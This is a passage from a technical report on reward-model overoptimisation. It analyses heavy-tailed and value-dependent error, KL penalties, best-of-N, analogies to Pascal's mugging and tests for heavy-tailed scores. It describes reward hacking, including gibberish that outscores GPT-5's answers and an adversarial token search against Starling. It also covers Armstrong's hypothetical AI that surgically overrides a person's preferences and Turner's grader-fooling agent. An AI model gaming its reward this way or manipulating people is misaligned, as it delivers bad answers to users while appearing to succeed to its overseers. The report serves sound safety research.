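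Even a small heavy-tailed component in the error can make extreme scores much less reliable. Suppose the error is Gaussian except in one output in 10,000, where it comes from the Student-t distribution. An answer that scores 4 is still right 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% under purely Gaussian error. This falls to 81% at a score of 5 and 60% at a score of 10. Scores above 5 occur only about once in 11 million samples, so best-of-N would almost never find them. Reinforcement learning could still reach them if it gradually made such outputs more common.

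How soon best-of-N loses its advantage over random choice depends on how heavy the error's tail is. Under Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, the advantage eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Error with ν = 30 is heavy-tailed, but it would look Gaussian at any practical N. In the example with ν = 3, the winner of a million draws would be right only about 52% of the time.

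Gui and colleagues also show that, for independent errors, if log p is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace error, average true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. If log p is not concave, which is the case for every heavy-tailed error, there is always some two-valued V for which average true value falls over part of the range.

### When the error depends on true value

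If a reward model's error is independent of true quality, a better output is at least as likely as a worse one to score above a given threshold, so selecting outputs above that threshold cannot do worse on average than choosing at random. Without independence, selection can do worse than random, even if every error is Gaussian with mean zero.

Return to the answers that are right half the time, but let the error have a standard deviation of 0.5 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. The odds of being right at score s are then

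2 · exp(s²/2 − 2(s − 1)²)

The chance that an answer is right peaks at 80%, at a score of 1.33, then falls to 67% at 2, 34% at 2.5 and 6% at 3. Most of the highest-scoring answers are wrong because the reward model makes larger errors on wrong answers, and these can exceed the one-point advantage of right answers. The base policy exceeds a score of 3 about once in 1,450 samples, so the problem arises even without extreme scores. The reward model would also seem respectable in an ordinary test, because it scores right answers above wrong ones 81% of the time.

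Gui and colleagues prove the general result. Let V be bounded, and let the error of an output with true value v be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). If σ is continuous and positive, and has its maximum at a single value v* that the base policy's outputs can take or come arbitrarily close to, then

E[V | U = s] → v* as s → ∞, and A(N) → v* as N → ∞

The proof uses the exponent of the Gaussian density, −(s − v)²/(2σ(v)²), where s is the score, v is the true value and σ(v) is the standard deviation of the error. Increasing σ(v) raises this exponent by an amount that grows with s², while increasing v raises it by an amount that grows only with s. As s grows, selection therefore converges on the outputs that the reward model scores least reliably. This is worse than choosing at random if those outputs are worse than average, but it finds the best outputs if their scores are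 the noisiest. The result also covers errors that scale with the true value, such as U = V(1 + ε) with Gaussian ε. In that case, selection leads to the worst possible output if it is further from zero than the best one.

The counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, where only outputs with true value V between −1 and 1 have any error, works in a similar way. Average true value is 0.87 at a score of 2, falls to 0.29 at a score of 4, rises to 0.96 at a score of 100, and tends to 1 as scores increase further. If every output had the same error variance, average true value would grow without limit as scores increased, so making the scores more accurate for the best outputs makes selection worse here. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* concludes that successes under light-tailed error can be "for the wrong reason", because they require the reward model to overrate good outputs as much as bad ones.

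### Does dependence matter more than heavy tails?

Leo Gao, the first author of the 2022 scaling-law paper, commented on the Alignment Forum post that he thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from error that depends on true value than from error that is independent and heavy-tailed. A reviewer on the forum argued the same point. The reviewer wrote that people choose a measure because it works in familiar situations, and that elsewhere it may have no relation to the goal, or an inverse one. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Superhumanly clever manipulation in a research proposal would likewise make an expert's usually informative opinion of it uninformative. The reviewer did not expect such failures to behave like independent random noise.

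Another commenter noted that anyone can define X as U − V, but asked why that difference should be independent of V in any realistic case.

The researchers who wrote both the post and the later paper conceded that independence is a strong assumption. They expected similar results to hold under weaker assumptions, although their counterexample shows that unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough. They also agreed that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is "overall more important", but earlier papers had already formalised it. According to the later paper, real reward models seem to violate independence.

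The tail of the error still matters, even though the critics are probably right about which assumption fails more often. If the tail is heavy enough, an extreme score almost always means an extreme error, so the output's expected true quality is the average for outputs with extreme errors. When error and true quality are independent, that average is the same as the base policy's. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers is presumably far worse. A heavy tail explains why such outputs score highest, but how bad they are depends on how error is related to true quality. When the tail is light, dependence alone can still make the highest-scoring outputs bad, as the example with noisier wrong answers shows.

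### How true value fell in experiments

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. In this report's notation, the small model's score is U and the gold model's score is V.

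The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy and the gold score measured from its starting level:

best-of-N: V = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: V = d · (α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly after its peak and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

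Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not overoptimise more. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though this might depend on the training settings.

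These curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, the small reward model chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

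Independent Gaussian error cannot produce such a decline in the average, because under the Gaussian formula true value always rises with the learned score. That would account for the α term but not for β. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the error had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law was involved, and they favoured the extremal form. For instance, if longer answers tend to be better in the training data, a reward model might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

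Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining open reward models. These models appeared to have light tails, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and true value. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed error. Independent heavy-tailed error could produce a rise and a fall, but it could not take best-of-N below its starting level. The fitted best-of-N curve falls below that level once d exceeds α/β. If the formula still holds at that distance, independent error of any kind cannot be the full explanation.

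Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by β · d · log k. They had not tested this estimate, and they expected it to fail when the stages became very short.

### What later studies found

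The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgements to measure true value. When fitted to win rate as a function of KL divergence, the curve had half the typical error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

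Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and asked how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. They assume that true values are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, and prove that

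gain in true value ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data comes from simple counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, nothing is known about the rest, and the best of 2M Gaussian draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by just 37%. The bound suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger budget has no further information to use.

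To test this, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish it from √(log M) for this model. For the larger reward models, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. The pattern also held when label noise changed a third of the comparisons.

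The result concerns the height of the peak, not the fall after it. The study also trained no policy. It implemented KL-penalised optimisation by reweighting the same 8,192 responses per prompt, which would seldom include an output that the base policy produces once in a million samples. Gui and colleagues found that, on other fixed sets of responses, true value rarely fell as N grew, and did so only in code generation. Reinforcement learning can reach much rarer outputs than either study sampled.

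## The resemblance to Pascal's mugging and where it ends

A few outputs too rare to appear in any ordinary sample can determine what reinforcement learning produces. Philosophers have debated a similar problem, Pascal's mugging, since 2007, and several of their answers have counterparts among the safeguards for reward models. The comparison is useful, but it misleads if taken literally, because scores can be dangerous without being astronomically large.

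### The thought experiment

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again. The threat is almost certainly empty, but anyone who weighs outcomes by their probability has to ask whether the chance that it is real is small enough to offset the number of deaths.

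Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, does not make the probability of the mugger's threat small enough to offset the number of people threatened. It gives a hypothesis that takes a program of K bits to describe a probability of roughly 2^(−K). Writing 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols, so a threat to that many people is hardly more complex than a threat to one. Even 100 extra bits would divide the probability by only about 10³⁰, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑↑3.

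Yudkowsky expected most people to laugh the threat off. He worried about an AI system that really did calculate this way, because tiny differences between tiny probabilities could then override everything else it took into account, and he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. He offers to pay back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks such a large repayment is much less likely.

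The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

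Pascal's earlier refusal worked because his probability fell as the promise grew. He lost the wallet by naming one probability for every possible promise. If p(v) is the probability of receiving a payoff v, and c is the price, someone who maximises expected value pays when

v · p(v) > c

The mugger can always win by promising a large enough payoff v if its expected value, v · p(v), grows without limit, meaning the payoff grows faster than its probability p(v) shrinks. If p(v) falls as 1/v², bigger promises have lower expected value.

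### Armstrong's version for reward learning

Stuart Armstrong's *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* (2017) applies the idea to an AI system that has to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. The system considers pairs of a reward and a planner, many of which fit the same behaviour. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes.

In Armstrong's example, the system can perform brain surgery that makes the person follow any policy it chooses. Let R be the reward that the person's ordinary behaviour would maximise, and W the value the system can expect from serving R. Of all the rewards the system considers possible, let M be the one it could satisfy to the highest degree after surgery, and let Ω be that value. The surgery would make the person behave exactly like someone who wanted M. Finally, let M′ be a combined reward that equals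 R if there is no surgery and M if there is. Three explanations then fit all the behaviour:

- The person is rational throughout, and the true reward is M′.
- The surgery overrides the person's preferences, and the true reward is R.
- The surgery overrides the person's preferences but happens to produce the behaviour the person wanted anyway, so the true reward is M′.

Any sensible observer would choose the explanation in which the true reward is R. But a good Bayesian avoids assigning a probability of zero, so M′ keeps some small probability ε. Without surgery, R and M′ agree, and the system expects W whichever is right. With surgery it expects about εΩ, ignoring any ordinary value that survives the operation. It therefore operates if

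εΩ > W

If W is 100 and ε is one in a million, Ω has to exceed 100 million. Whether it does depends on which rewards the system treats as possible. Armstrong suggests dividing each reward by its highest attainable value. Every reward would then have a maximum of 1, so a small ε could not outweigh an ordinary value near 1. He was not sure this would always work if the system set the scales once at the start. Resetting them later could make its choices inconsistent over time.

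A reader objected that nothing in the example shows Ω to be huge. The system has to reach Ω through behaviour that a human can carry out, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger can name any number. Armstrong replied that a reward such as "the human doesn't eat" is much easier to satisfy completely with a modified human than a realistic, complicated human reward is with an unmodified one. The system therefore compares the practical limit of a realistic reward with the highest theoretical limit of any reward.

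This explains why Ω would exceed W, but not why it would be a million times as large. If all rewards have the same maximum and the system can achieve 10% of it for the realistic reward, then Ω is ten times W, and the system operates only if ε is above 10%. The reader's objection therefore holds if rewards share a common scale, but not if some possible rewards have no upper limit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the same planner-reward pairs but confine rewards to the range from −1 to 1. The total over 100 steps then cannot exceed 100 whichever reward is right, so no reward can outweigh the others just by being on a larger scale. They count an AI system as overriding someone's preferences when it pushes the person into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward very badly, as the surgery does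 if the true reward is R.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result makes the small ε look optimistic. Behaviour alone cannot identify the reward, because any reward can produce the observed behaviour when paired with some planner. Preferring simple pairs does not fix this. One of the simplest combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Another, about as simple as the correct pair, has exactly the opposite reward. A system that relied on simplicity could therefore give a wrong reward a large probability, and it would then go wrong even without an enormous payoff. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such systems need assumptions about what people value that observation cannot supply.

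### What changes with a fixed reward model

The system in Armstrong's example is uncertain which reward is right. When a language model is trained against one fixed reward model, there is no such uncertainty, because every output has a definite score. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is therefore different. The extreme score corresponds to the mugger's promised payoff, the exploit's frequency under the base policy to the small probability that the promise is true, and the true value lost in training to the victim's wallet.

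The two problems are still alike in two ways. Expected value and average score are both linear in the payoff, so one large enough payoff can outweigh everything else. The outcome also depends on whether payoffs grow faster than some measure of their rarity.

But Pascal doubts that the mugger will keep his promise. If the mugger is honest, Pascal really does receive a thousand quadrillion happy days. In training, the policy receives the extreme score every time it produces the exploit, but the score overstates how good the output is. The expected-reward calculation does not include the chance that the reward model is wrong.

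Suppose a developer trusts the average score of GPT-5's answers, 17.48, and thinks the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is worth either its full 43.78 points or no more than random tokens, which score −3.42. To prefer the gibberish on expected value, the developer would need to be at least 44% sure that it deserved its score, and no one who had read it would be that sure. A person with even moderate doubts would reject the gibberish, but optimisation selects it because it uses the score without discounting it for doubt.

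A true Pascal's mugging can reappear when developers average the scores of several reward models. If one model in a hundred gives an output 10,000 points and the others give it zero, the average is 100. This calculation has the same structure as Armstrong's example, with ε = 1% and Ω = 10,000.

The two small probabilities also differ in kind. Pascal's is a degree of belief. Evidence can change it, but paying the mugger cannot, so if Pascal pays, he will almost certainly lose his wallet and get nothing. The exploit's is a sampling frequency, which training can raise. An output that the base policy produces once in a million samples can become half of what the new policy produces. The new policy then reliably gets extreme scores while giving users bad answers.

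Training is harder to exploit than Pascal in one respect. Pascal can act on the mugger's offer as soon as he hears it, but reinforcement learning has to sample an exploit before its score can affect an update. It takes about 700,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output. Best-of-N also has to sample an exploit before it can select it.

### How large the payoff has to be

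If the wallet is worth 1, Pascal's expected gain is positive only when the payoff exceeds 1/p. Under a KL penalty, a region of outputs with base probability q receives most of the policy's probability once its score advantage exceeds β · ln(1/q). The table compares the two thresholds, with β = 1.

| Probability p or frequency q | Payoff needed to persuade Pascal | Score advantage needed under the KL penalty |
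|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| one in a million | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |
| one in 10 quadrillion | 10¹⁶ | 36.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 |

The requirements differ so much because Pascal has to accept the odds, while the policy can change them for a penalty that grows only with the logarithm of the change. At the odds Pascal gave the mugger, an exploit would need an advantage of just 37 points at β = 1, or 3.7 points at β = 0.1.

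A tail can therefore be heavy enough to defeat a KL penalty even if it is too light for a Pascal's mugging to work. Suppose the chance of receiving more than t is t⁻³. A promise of 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion and an expected value of one millionth, and larger promises are worth even less. Yet in the earlier Pareto example, which has this same tail, a policy gained about 15 points at a threshold of 1,000 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Checking a reward model only for scores large enough to make a mugging work would miss most of the dangerous cases.

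### Why every answer has a price

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why philosophers have not settled on a solution. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

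Every exchange looks like an improvement, but the final ticket looks far worse than the original. A theory of value must therefore be reckless, be timid, or deny transitivity, the rule that a chain of improvements always ends somewhere better than it began. On a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. On a timid theory, it is sometimes not worth accepting a slightly lower probability, however much larger the payoff becomes. These are the only options, because if every small step can be an improvement and transitivity holds, the last ticket has to be better than the first.

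An optimiser that ranks policies by a single number cannot rank them in a cycle, so it must be either reckless or timid. It is reckless if it maximises the average of an unbounded score.

More caution about risk does not help by itself. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory that replaces a probability p with a smaller weight r(p), so a payoff with utility u contributes r(p) · u. If r(p) is above zero and u has no upper limit, a large enough payoff still outweighs the alternatives. Raising β has a similar weakness when the learned score has a heavy tail.

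### Bounded utility and capped scores

The simplest way to stop the mugger is to put an upper limit on utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, Pascal will never give up one happy day for a chance smaller than one in a million. Under expected-value theory, such a limit is what makes a theory timid.

Beckstead and Thomas show how strange timidity can be. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We then change it to save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have succeeded, it saves only 999. This seems plainly better. Each further change multiplies the main payoff by ten and saves one fewer life in the bad case. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody in the bad case. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, and so that at least one of the changes was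 not an improvement.

Bounded value also makes the value of present choices depend on distant events. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, total value would be close to its limit, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth would add almost nothing to it.

The engineering counterpart is a cap on the learned score. If the cap leaves every output at most B points above the ordinary ones, regions rarer than about e^(−B/β) cannot dominate the outputs. With B = 5 and β = 1, the cap protects against regions rarer than about one in 150. At β = 0.1, the same cap protects only against regions rarer than about 2 in 10²², so a cap that looks strict may do little when the penalty is weak.

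Capping the learned reward U has smaller drawbacks than bounding utility to avoid Pascal's mugging. Bounding utility changes what an agent values, and the thought experiments stipulate that the large payoffs are real. Capping U leaves the true value V unchanged and only discards unreliable scores. What exists in other galaxies doesn't affect the capped score either, because the reward model scores one answer at a time. The remaining drawback is that the cap gives the same score to a good answer and a much better one, which is serious only if the reward model's scores could distinguish them in that range.

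A single uncapped reward model can undo the protection that caps provide, because the average of nine capped models and one uncapped model has no cap. This parallels Beckstead and Thomas's argument that someone who is unsure which theory of value is right, and averages over theories by expected utility, has to be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory.

### Ignoring small probabilities

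Another answer is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. According to Beckstead and Thomas, Monton (2019) defended this view and named it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in a 1714 letter.

The simple form of the rule fails when every outcome is improbable. If someone will receive between zero and one extra year of life, and every exact length is equally likely, each length has probability zero. The rule's results also depend on how finely one divides outcomes. Ten more happy years may be likely even though each detailed way of spending them is improbable.

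This problem is especially severe for language models. If each token of a 500-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. A probability threshold applied to individual texts would therefore exclude nearly every long answer, good or bad.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair they call tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst outcomes, up to some small total probability at each end, except to break ties. A developer could do something similar by ignoring differences in score among the top 0.1% of outputs. The developer would have to measure that 0.1% under the base policy, because under the current policy an exploit would leave the ignored group as soon as it became common enough.

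Tail discounting is still timid, because no payoff can compensate for a probability just below the threshold. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the approach either leads back to reckless choices or produces cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help. The more practical problem for developers is that ignoring rare outputs can also mean losing the improvement that optimisation was supposed to bring, for example when the base policy finds a correct solution to a hard problem only once in ten million attempts.

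### Shrinking extraordinary estimates

A third answer keeps expected value but refuses to take estimates literally. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, argues that a rough estimate should move towards what experience suggests is normal. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mugger's offer has an estimated value of X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Weighting each source of information by the inverse of its variance gives an expected value of

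X / (X² + 1)

This is 0.5 for X = 1, about 0.1 for X = 10 and about 0.001 for X = 1,000. Bigger promises are worth less, so the mugger fails even if we don't bound utility or ignore any probability.

The result depends on how quickly the error grows. If its variance were X rather than X², the expected value would be X/(X + 1), which rises towards 1. If its variance were fixed at 1, the expected value would be X/2, which grows without limit, and the mugger would win again. The result also depends on the Gaussian prior, which makes enormous values extremely improbable. Yudkowsky's problem uses a prior based on description length, which does not. Karnofsky's calculation therefore replaces the assumption behind the mugging and does not show that an agent with Yudkowsky's prior could resist it.

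Someone also has to choose the prior. GiveWell cites a beer-rating site that added ten average reviews to each beer's real ones. The site didn't explain why it chose ten, and its rankings had apparently changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

The counterpart for a reward model is to estimate V from U instead of treating them as equal. When the error is heavy-tailed and independent of V, this estimate returns to the base policy's average at extreme scores, much as Karnofsky's formula returns to zero. But a uniform correction cannot demote an exploit. To do that, a developer needs to know that the exploit's score is less reliable than others. Pascal can see that he is dealing with a mugger, but a reward model gives only a number, so the developer has to estimate the score's reliability from another source, and that estimate may also be wrong for unusual outputs.

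### Would an agent that understood its own search refuse?

Yudkowsky wondered whether his reluctance to pay came from an instinct to resist arguments "anyone could make". Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a capable agent could have a principled version of this instinct, as long as its goal was not to get high evaluations.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about plans that she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement, he might discover as he becomes more intelligent that strange symbols on a blackboard make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and his goal would give him no reason not to write them.

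The child who cares about work can also misjudge a plan, but he has a reason to avoid being fooled. If he understands his own thinking, he can predict that searching every conceivable plan for the one he rates highest would find one that fools him. That plan would probably involve little work, so the search is a bad idea by his own standards. He would instead consider a few sensible plans and think about where better ones might come from. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent agent, so he thought they should stop designing agents to maximise a grader's output.

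Critics asked how the mother would give her son the right value. She has to use her own judgement to teach him, and he might learn to value difficulty, choose ever harder courses and get worse marks. An AI system rewarded for making diamonds might likewise learn to value pictures of diamonds, if its trainers mistook some pictures for real diamonds. It would pursue the wrong goal just as effectively, without trying to fool anyone. Turner replied that values need not be perfect, since people with somewhat different ideas of hard work still work hard. This is plausible for small differences, but training might produce larger ones.

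Another critic replied that an agent with no goal except a high rating has no reason to call the rating mistaken, and one of Turner's defenders conceded this. A third critic pointed out that people reflect on their own thinking and still fall for cults and bad ideologies, so even a limited search can come across ideas that mislead the searcher.

One commenter compared limited search to drawing plans from a person's ordinary habits of thought and favouring the better ones. Mathematically, this resembles maximising value with a KL penalty, with those habits as the base policy. If the comparison is right, reflection does not guarantee protection, because a rare plan with a sufficiently inflated rating could still be chosen.

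Turner's argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, and he explicitly set aside the use of grades as a training signal. The algorithm that updates a language model has no values that could lead it to reject a high score. The language model might still avoid outputs that it recognised as exploits, which would lower their frequency q. If it avoided them completely, training would have no exploits to reinforce. But if it only made them a thousand times rarer, the score advantage they needed to take over would rise by just 6.9β points.

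## Testing whether a reward model's scores have a heavy tail

A KL penalty can limit reward hacking through extreme scores only if outputs become rare fast enough under the base policy as the score increases. Before training, a developer can test this by sampling outputs from the base policy, plotting their scores, and then searching for high-scoring outputs that sampling would miss.

### Sampling and plotting

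The samples should come from the base policy, on the prompts that training will use. The scores should be the ones the optimiser will receive, because rescaling can change the tail. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking, so best-of-N would pick the same responses, but any power above 2 gives a Gaussian score a heavy tail.

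Plotting each prompt's scores separately also helps. Some prompts have more variable scores than others, and pooling normal distributions with different spreads can make the scores look heavier-tailed than a normal distribution.

A normal probability plot compares the sorted scores with those that a normal distribution would typically produce. It plots the i-th smallest of n scores on the vertical axis against Φ⁻¹((i − ½)/n) on the horizontal axis, where Φ⁻¹ converts a cumulative probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Normally distributed scores lie close to a straight line. If the right-hand end curves upwards, the highest scores are larger than a normal distribution would typically produce.

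An exponential tail, which marks the border between light and heavy, also curves upwards on this plot, so a second plot is needed. It shows only the n scores above some threshold, with the ith smallest at horizontal position −ln(1 − (i − ½)/n). On this second plot, an exponential tail gives a straight line, a heavy tail keeps getting steeper, and a thinner tail flattens out.

### The Hill estimator

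The Hill estimator measures how heavy a tail is, on the assumption that P(U > x) is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x. Let x₁ be the highest score, x₂ the next highest, and so on. For a chosen number k of top scores,

H = (1/k) · [ln(x₁/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(xₖ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)]

H estimates 1/α, with a standard error of about H/√k. Suppose the five highest scores are 40, 20, 15, 12 and 10, and k is 4. Dividing each of the first four scores by the fifth and taking natural logarithms gives 1.39, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18. Their average, H, is 0.67, so α is about 1.5. The standard error of H is 0.33, half of H itself, so four scores are too few to estimate α reliably.

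The zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, which creates a further problem. In this example, adding 100 to every score lowers H to 0.10 and raises α to about 10. A developer can avoid this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is 1/α for a power law, zero for an exponential tail, and negative for many tails with an upper limit.

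Even with a sensible zero point, a single value of H is hard to interpret because H is positive for light tails too. The table gives the value H approaches in large samples from four distributions.

| Share of scores used | Normal | Exponential | e^(−√t) | Pareto, t⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 5% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| top 1% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| top 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

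H stays constant for the Pareto distribution and falls towards zero for the others, including e^(−√t), whose tail is heavy enough that a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking. An H that never levels off is therefore evidence against a power law but not against every heavy tail, so the exponential plot is still necessary.

### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues applied these tests to a small OpenAssistant reward model, based on the language model Pythia 1.4B, and to the larger reward model Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

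The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked normally distributed. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were also close to normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The exponential plot of these Starling scores flattened out, and H never settled on a stable value.

Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and H was about 0.20 over part of its range. That H would imply an α of 5, but an exponential tail can give a similar H. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama result because a language model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. That is reasonable, although the Llama texts started with five random tokens, so they were not typical replies to users either.

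Sampling 16,000 texts will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, so Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search that changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. After 1,000 steps, the best string scored 2.24, compared with a base score of −0.33 for Llama. Its natural log probability under Llama was −1,339.70.

Consider a policy that behaves like Llama 99% of the time and returns this string the other 1%. Its KL divergence and gain in average score are

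KL ≈ 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

gain = 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257 points

The paper prints a minus sign where there should be a plus sign in both sums, but its stated results match the sums with plus signs used here. The string's advantage is therefore 2.57 points, not the 1.90 given by the printed subtraction. The string would dominate a KL-penalised policy only if β were below about 0.0019, compared with 0.0014 for an advantage of 1.90.

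A policy that returned only the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's outputs by score would have the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats. If the scores were normally distributed, that policy's average score would be 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The string would then raise the average score more for the same KL divergence only if one standard deviation were less than about 0.005 points.

This result offers limited reassurance because the search ignored how probable the string was. The string's negative log-probability averages about 10 nats per token over 133 tokens, close to the 10.4 nats for tokens chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. A search that also favoured probable text might find a string that scores slightly lower but requires much less KL divergence to produce. The calculation also covers only one exact string, and exploiting a flaw shared by many texts would require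 less KL divergence.

### What light-tailed scores leave open

An exploit that makes up one in 100,000 outputs has an 85% chance of being absent from 16,000 samples. At β = 0.1, it would need an advantage of only 1.15 points to dominate the policy's outputs. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for best-of-N, a heavy-tailed component can be too rare to change the observed results, so no set of samples can guarantee what happens when N exceeds the number of samples.

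Text length is limited, so scores always have a maximum and their tail can't be heavy in the strict sense, though it can behave like a heavy tail below that maximum. Many reward models also cap the score by normalising the network's final activations to a roughly fixed size before a linear layer turns them into a score. The practical question is whether undeserved scores can exceed ordinary ones by more than β · ln(1/q), where q is the base probability of the outputs that receive them.

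A stronger search may find such scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that they could not search every possible sequence, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. In the later gibberish experiments, Zhang and colleagues also attacked a second reward model, based on the language model Qwen. It gave their gibberish an average of up to 16.86 points, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

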